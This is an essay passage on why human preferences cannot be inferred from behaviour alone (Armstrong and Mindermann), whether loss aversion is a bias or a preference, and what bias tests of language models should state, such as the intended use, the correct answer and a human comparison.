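Even the conjunction rule allows more than one way to correct an error. The earlier answerer gave a 20% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 30% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. Those answers could be corrected by raising the first number to 30%, lowering the second to 20% or less, or moving both to 25%. Moving both changes the numbers least, measured by squared distance, but someone still has to decide that a correction should stay as close as possible to the mistaken answers.

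A correct answer is harder to specify for choices, because we have to know what people were trying to achieve before we can remove the errors from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't work out people's goals from their behaviour alone, even if we prefer simpler explanations.

They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, describes what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. A planner, p, describes how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias. The explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's actual behaviour, which they write as π:

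p(R) = π

Consider someone who turns down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| As much money as possible | Badly, because she gives losses too much weight |
| Above all, not to lose money | Perfectly |
| To turn down the bet, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of declining |
| To accept the bet | As badly as possible, by always doing what she wants least |

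The first step of the proof is that any reward function can fit a person's behaviour. For any reward function R, we can describe a planner that ignores R and produces her policy π. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that we already know what she would do in every situation.

The last three explanations in the table are silly, and one would hope to rule them out because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Their argument runs as follows:

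1. Take the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour, whatever it is.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function produces her complete behaviour.
3. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into one of the silly explanations. For instance, they can define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
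4. The silly explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

By a similar argument, simplicity isn't enough to determine even whether she wants something or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, the two changes cancel out, so her predicted behaviour is the same. The program is barely longer.

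Acting on its guess could have serious consequences for the system. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that any policy the system adopts will be very bad for some reward function, with a shortfall at least half the largest possible. The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones. It has to account for exactly how strong each bias is, including why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result they do prove depends on which programming language is used to measure length, and nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. Even so, we could use simplicity to find out what people want only if we had a good reason to think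 that the right explanation is much shorter than its rivals, and nobody has offered one.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. On their account, observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but once someone adds a few of them, data might supply the rest. Researchers commonly assume that people choose the best option most often and make random slips. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because the method treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

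Another reply is to ask people what they want. This helps in practice, but what people say is behaviour too, and we have to assume that it is sincere and well considered. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Looking inside the brain might do more, since the proof treats two planners as equivalent if they produce the same actions. A scan could perhaps show that a person really does compare outcomes rather than follow a fixed habit. We would still need an assumption to decide which brain signals stood for something the person wanted.

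The result applies to language models. A perfect base model would accurately predict how people behave in every context described in text, which is roughly the knowledge the proof assumes, but those predictions alone would not determine which parts of the behaviour to remove.

A defender of the instruction can answer that text also contains people's judgements about which choices are mistakes, so a model could learn their shared assumptions and leave out whatever people call a bias. This is probably the most practical version of the proposal, and it may work well for errors such as the conjunction fallacy. But it makes people's opinions the standard, so the developer has to decide whose opinions count. Most people may endorse a common mistake, and experts disagree about some alleged biases.

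### Loss aversion as an error or a preference

Loss aversion is one of the disputed biases. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of equal gains would turn down a coin toss to win 150 or lose 100, because they value it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100, or −25. Someone who weighs both equally would value it at +25 and accept.

Zhou and colleagues treat loss aversion as a failure of practical rationality, and a model gets a better score on their benchmark for showing less of it. They also mention that people use models both to simulate humans and as assistants. A model used for simulation would be defective if it lacked loss aversion and the people it simulates had it.

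Turning down the toss could be called a preference. If losing $100 would make someone more miserable than winning $150 would make her happy, refusing spares her a likely regret. Logic and probability don't require her to care about gains and losses equally.

The case for calling it an error is that what counts as a loss often depends on how the outcomes are described. In the earlier choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, the description alone changed what most people chose. It is hard to argue that both choices reflect what the same person wants from the same outcomes.

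Suppose she has the chance to take the $150 toss 100 times. If she accepts every time, she will gain $2,500 on average. She will lose money overall only if she wins fewer than 40 tosses, which has a probability of about 2%. If she cares only about her total at the end, turning the tosses down one by one is a mistake, even if she gives a final loss twice the weight of a final gain. But if every lost toss hurts her, however well the series ends, she may be right to refuse. Her refusals look the same in both cases, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

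An adviser can show her the figures for the whole series and ask whether she minds the individual losses or only the total, without having to settle this for people in general. Taking her answer at face value is a modest normative assumption, and she can correct it.

Loss aversion can be defended as a preference only for the person who has to live with the loss. A model that turns down good bets on behalf of a user who cares only about the total outcome is giving that user bad advice, because it spares no one any regret.

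### Unstated uses and comforting errors

Judging an answer by its use is difficult when nobody has stated the use. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that when a request arrives through another company's software, the assistant can't know whether there is a separate user or what that user will see. A question about a medical test might come from a patient or a researcher comparing the model's errors with doctors'.

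A developer can deal with this by choosing a default. A good reason to make it the correct answer is that a mistaken default could harm the patient much more than the researcher. The researcher knows that the common answer and the correct answer differ, and can ask for the common one in an extra sentence. The patient may not know this, and so can't notice that the model has given the wrong one.

A harder objection is that some users want to be told something false. A man who has lost a third of his savings on one company's shares might ask an assistant to assure him that the price is bound to recover. He would prefer reassurance to the truth, so an assistant that tells him the price may never recover is misaligned by Chen and colleagues' definition.

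One could answer that he also wants to keep the rest of his savings, and that this wish matters more. That is plausible if he still owns the shares, because he may act on the reply, but less so if he has already sold them. In either case, ranking his wishes means deciding which of them reflects what he really wants, and his behaviour alone can't establish that.

OpenAI's rules limit how far a user's wishes can justify an answer. For users who express distress or ungrounded beliefs, its October 2025 guidance recommends "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". OpenAI wrote this for mental health, but the same approach would suit the investor, since the assistant could sympathise with him about the loss without predicting a recovery. He could still ask openly for a comforting story, and would then know it was a story.

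How a model is used determines much of the standard for a correct answer, including whether the model is giving advice or writing fiction. But part of the standard comes from the developer's decision that some false answers are defective even when a user would welcome them. That decision rests on the value of truth or on the user's welfare.

### What a bias test should state

Many disputes about whether a model is irrational could be avoided if researchers stated a few things before scoring its answers:

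- **The use.** A test should state whether the model is advising someone, simulating a group of people or playing a character. If the result is meant to cover several uses, each needs its own score.
- **The correct answer and the reason for it.** For a conjunction problem, the reason is a rule of probability. For a gamble, it depends on someone's goals, so the test should state whose goals they are and how the model could have known them.
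- **The human comparison, if there is one.** Calling an error human-like requires answers from a named group of people to the same questions. A claim about imitation also requires enough replies from the model to compare the spread of answers, along with the temperature.
- **Whether the model can do better.** Researchers should try a prompt that makes the desired answer clear. If the error disappears, the model had the ability but didn't use it.

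A test might ask the model to advise an adult who is choosing between $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The prompt would state that the adult can easily afford to win nothing and wants the most money on average. The correct advice is then to gamble, because the gamble pays $10 on average. A model that recommends the $5 in 60% of its replies gives bad advice in those replies, even if 60% of people would take the $5.
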